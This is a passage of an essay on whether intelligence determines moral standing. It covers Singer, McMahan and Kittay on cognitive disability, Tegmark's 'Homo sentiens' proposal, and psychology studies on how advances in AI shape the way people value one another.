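Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, holds that equal pains count equally, no matter who feels them or how intelligent that being is. He likes to quote Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, who wrote in 1809 that although Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding, "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". But Singer thinks killing is different from causing pain, because a being that is aware of itself over time and has plans loses more by dying. In "Speciesism and Moral Status" (2009) he proposed giving up the idea that all human lives have equal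 value, a position many people find shocking. Moral status would instead depend partly on cognitive ability, for humans and animals alike, and some people with profound disabilities would have a lower status than some apes.

Jeff McMahan reaches a similar position in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He asks why killing a human being should be worse than killing an animal with the same mental capacities. He doesn't think belonging to the human species can be the reason, since that is a biological fact about someone, as race is. If he is right, the Vatican can't rely on shared human nature alone and needs God's love to complete its argument. McMahan admits that his conclusion is disturbing, and thinks people should respond largely by treating animals much better.

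Eva Feder Kittay has argued with both of them. Her daughter, Sesha, has severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha cannot speak and needs help with nearly everything, but she loves music and the people close to her. Kittay objects that philosophers compare people like Sesha with pigs and dogs while knowing hardly anything about such people. She asks philosophers to get to know the people they use as examples, and to be modest about what they don't know. That is good advice, and by that standard some of their examples are careless. But a philosopher could follow it and still ask what would be true of someone whose abilities really matched a dog's.

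Kittay mainly argues that equal worth doesn't come from abilities. Everyone is "some mother's child", as she puts it in *Love's Labor* (1999), and is alive only because somebody looked after them when they could give nothing back. Anyone who treats Sesha as worth less also wrongs those who care for her, by treating their work as wasted. Kittay compares being human to belonging to a family, which doesn't expel a child for lack of talent.

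McMahan replies that such ties give parents special duties to their own children but do not explain what strangers owe to Sesha. Critics also point out that racists have talked of their race as a family. Kittay, whose parents survived the Holocaust, points to a different danger, because the Nazis murdered disabled people on the grounds that their lives were worth less. She explains convincingly why families value their members, but less completely why strangers must value them too.

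We can reject the claim that intelligence, defined as achieving goals, gives people their standing without settling this dispute. Singer and McMahan base standing on consciousness, self-awareness and a stake in one's own future. A chess computer has none of these, even if it wins often. Singer and Agata Sagan wrote in 2009 that whether robots should have rights would depend on whether they were conscious. Rawls, Singer, McMahan and Kittay disagree about a great deal, but none of them thinks that a being matters more because it is better at achieving its goals.

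### *Homo sentiens*

Tegmark keeps the narrow definition of intelligence and bases human worth on consciousness instead. People named their species *Homo sapiens*, from the Latin for "wise", and have been proud of being the cleverest creatures. Since machines may soon take that place, he suggests in *Life 3.0* that people call themselves *Homo sentiens*, after the ability to have conscious experiences. He thinks that without consciousness there would be no happiness, beauty, meaning or purpose.

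This view blocks the inference at its faulty step. Even if a program beat Maria at every task, she would enjoy an evening with her brother as much as before. The view also fits with what Tegmark and his co-authors wrote in 2014. Intelligence might have produced everything that civilization offers, while consciousness makes those products worth having.

On this view, Sesha counts fully because she plainly enjoys her music. But a pig also enjoys its food, so *Homo sentiens* doesn't distinguish human beings from other animals. Singer would welcome that conclusion, but the Vatican wouldn't. The Vatican would also ask about an unconscious patient. Tegmark could reply that someone under an anaesthetic still has the capacity for experience, but this wouldn't cover someone who will never wake up.

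If richer experience makes a being worth more, Elliot lost some of his worth when the tumour and the surgery flattened his feelings, which is a horrible thing to tell him. Tegmark can avoid this by borrowing Rawls's comparison with a circle, where every point inside is equally inside, and saying that anyone who has experiences at all has equal worth.

Tegmark may need the circle for machines as well, because he believes that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of. On this view, a machine could be conscious and might have experiences far beyond ours. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discussed such minds in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), including some that could get much more well-being than a person from the same resources. Someone could then draw the same bleak inference from consciousness instead of intelligence. For now, that inference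 would be harder to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure consciousness in a machine.

### How people respond to capable machines

Philosophers may reject the claim that intelligence determines moral standing while other people still believe it. Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested whether people hold a similar view in experiments published in 2022, with more than 2,000 participants. Most participants gave humans priority over animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. But other things being equal, they gave more weight to individuals with greater capacities. So people don't judge moral standing by intelligence alone, though it does seem to influence them.

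Santoro and Monin's 2023 "AI Effect" paper reports five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, on what happens when people think about advances in AI. Simmons (2023) describes the design in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. The researchers listed twenty human attributes. Ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, were shared with AI. The other ten, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

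About 800 people then read an article, half about "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Afterwards, they rated how essential each human attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. People did not play down the shared attributes, though the researchers had expected them to.

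The participants therefore did roughly what Tegmark recommends. They put more emphasis on things they thought machines lacked, and did not conclude that humans matter less. But being essential to humanity is not the same as having worth. The 200 people in the survey also rated humans above AI on all twenty attributes, even doing computations, so the experiments show how people respond when they think machines are catching up, not how they would respond to being overtaken. There is also a risk that, if humour and relationships become essential to being human, someone who has little of either will seem less human.

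Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill suspected that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as having a mind, but a lesser one, and then judge real people as more like the machine. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, which summarises their results, reports that people who had seen robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more willing to accept inhumane workplace practices, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. In another study, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees.

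The effect reversed when the robot seemed very unlike a person. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, the researchers told some participants that the robot had superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. Those participants dehumanised people less after watching it dance. A machine with greater powers made people seem more human, which is nearly the opposite of what the bleak inference predicts. But having X-ray vision is not the same as being better at everything, and some of the samples were small. The *Methodological Details Appendix* describes a supplementary study of 202 people that could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

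A larger experiment tested whether people care only about results. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a randomly chosen group that an AI system had written them and told the rest that a human professional had. Participants found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI, and the label also affected how much effort they were willing to contribute. The label should not have mattered to anyone who judged the work purely by its function. People do care who made something, which gives some protection against valuing one another only for results. But the finding also suggests that some people will find their own work less meaningful when they share it with machines.

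None of these experiments varied the definition of intelligence that people were given, so they can't show whether the goal-achievement definition changes how people value one another. Researchers could easily test this by explaining that definition to half of the participants and a broader one to the rest, then asking everyone which of several patients, some with cognitive disabilities, should get the last hospital bed.
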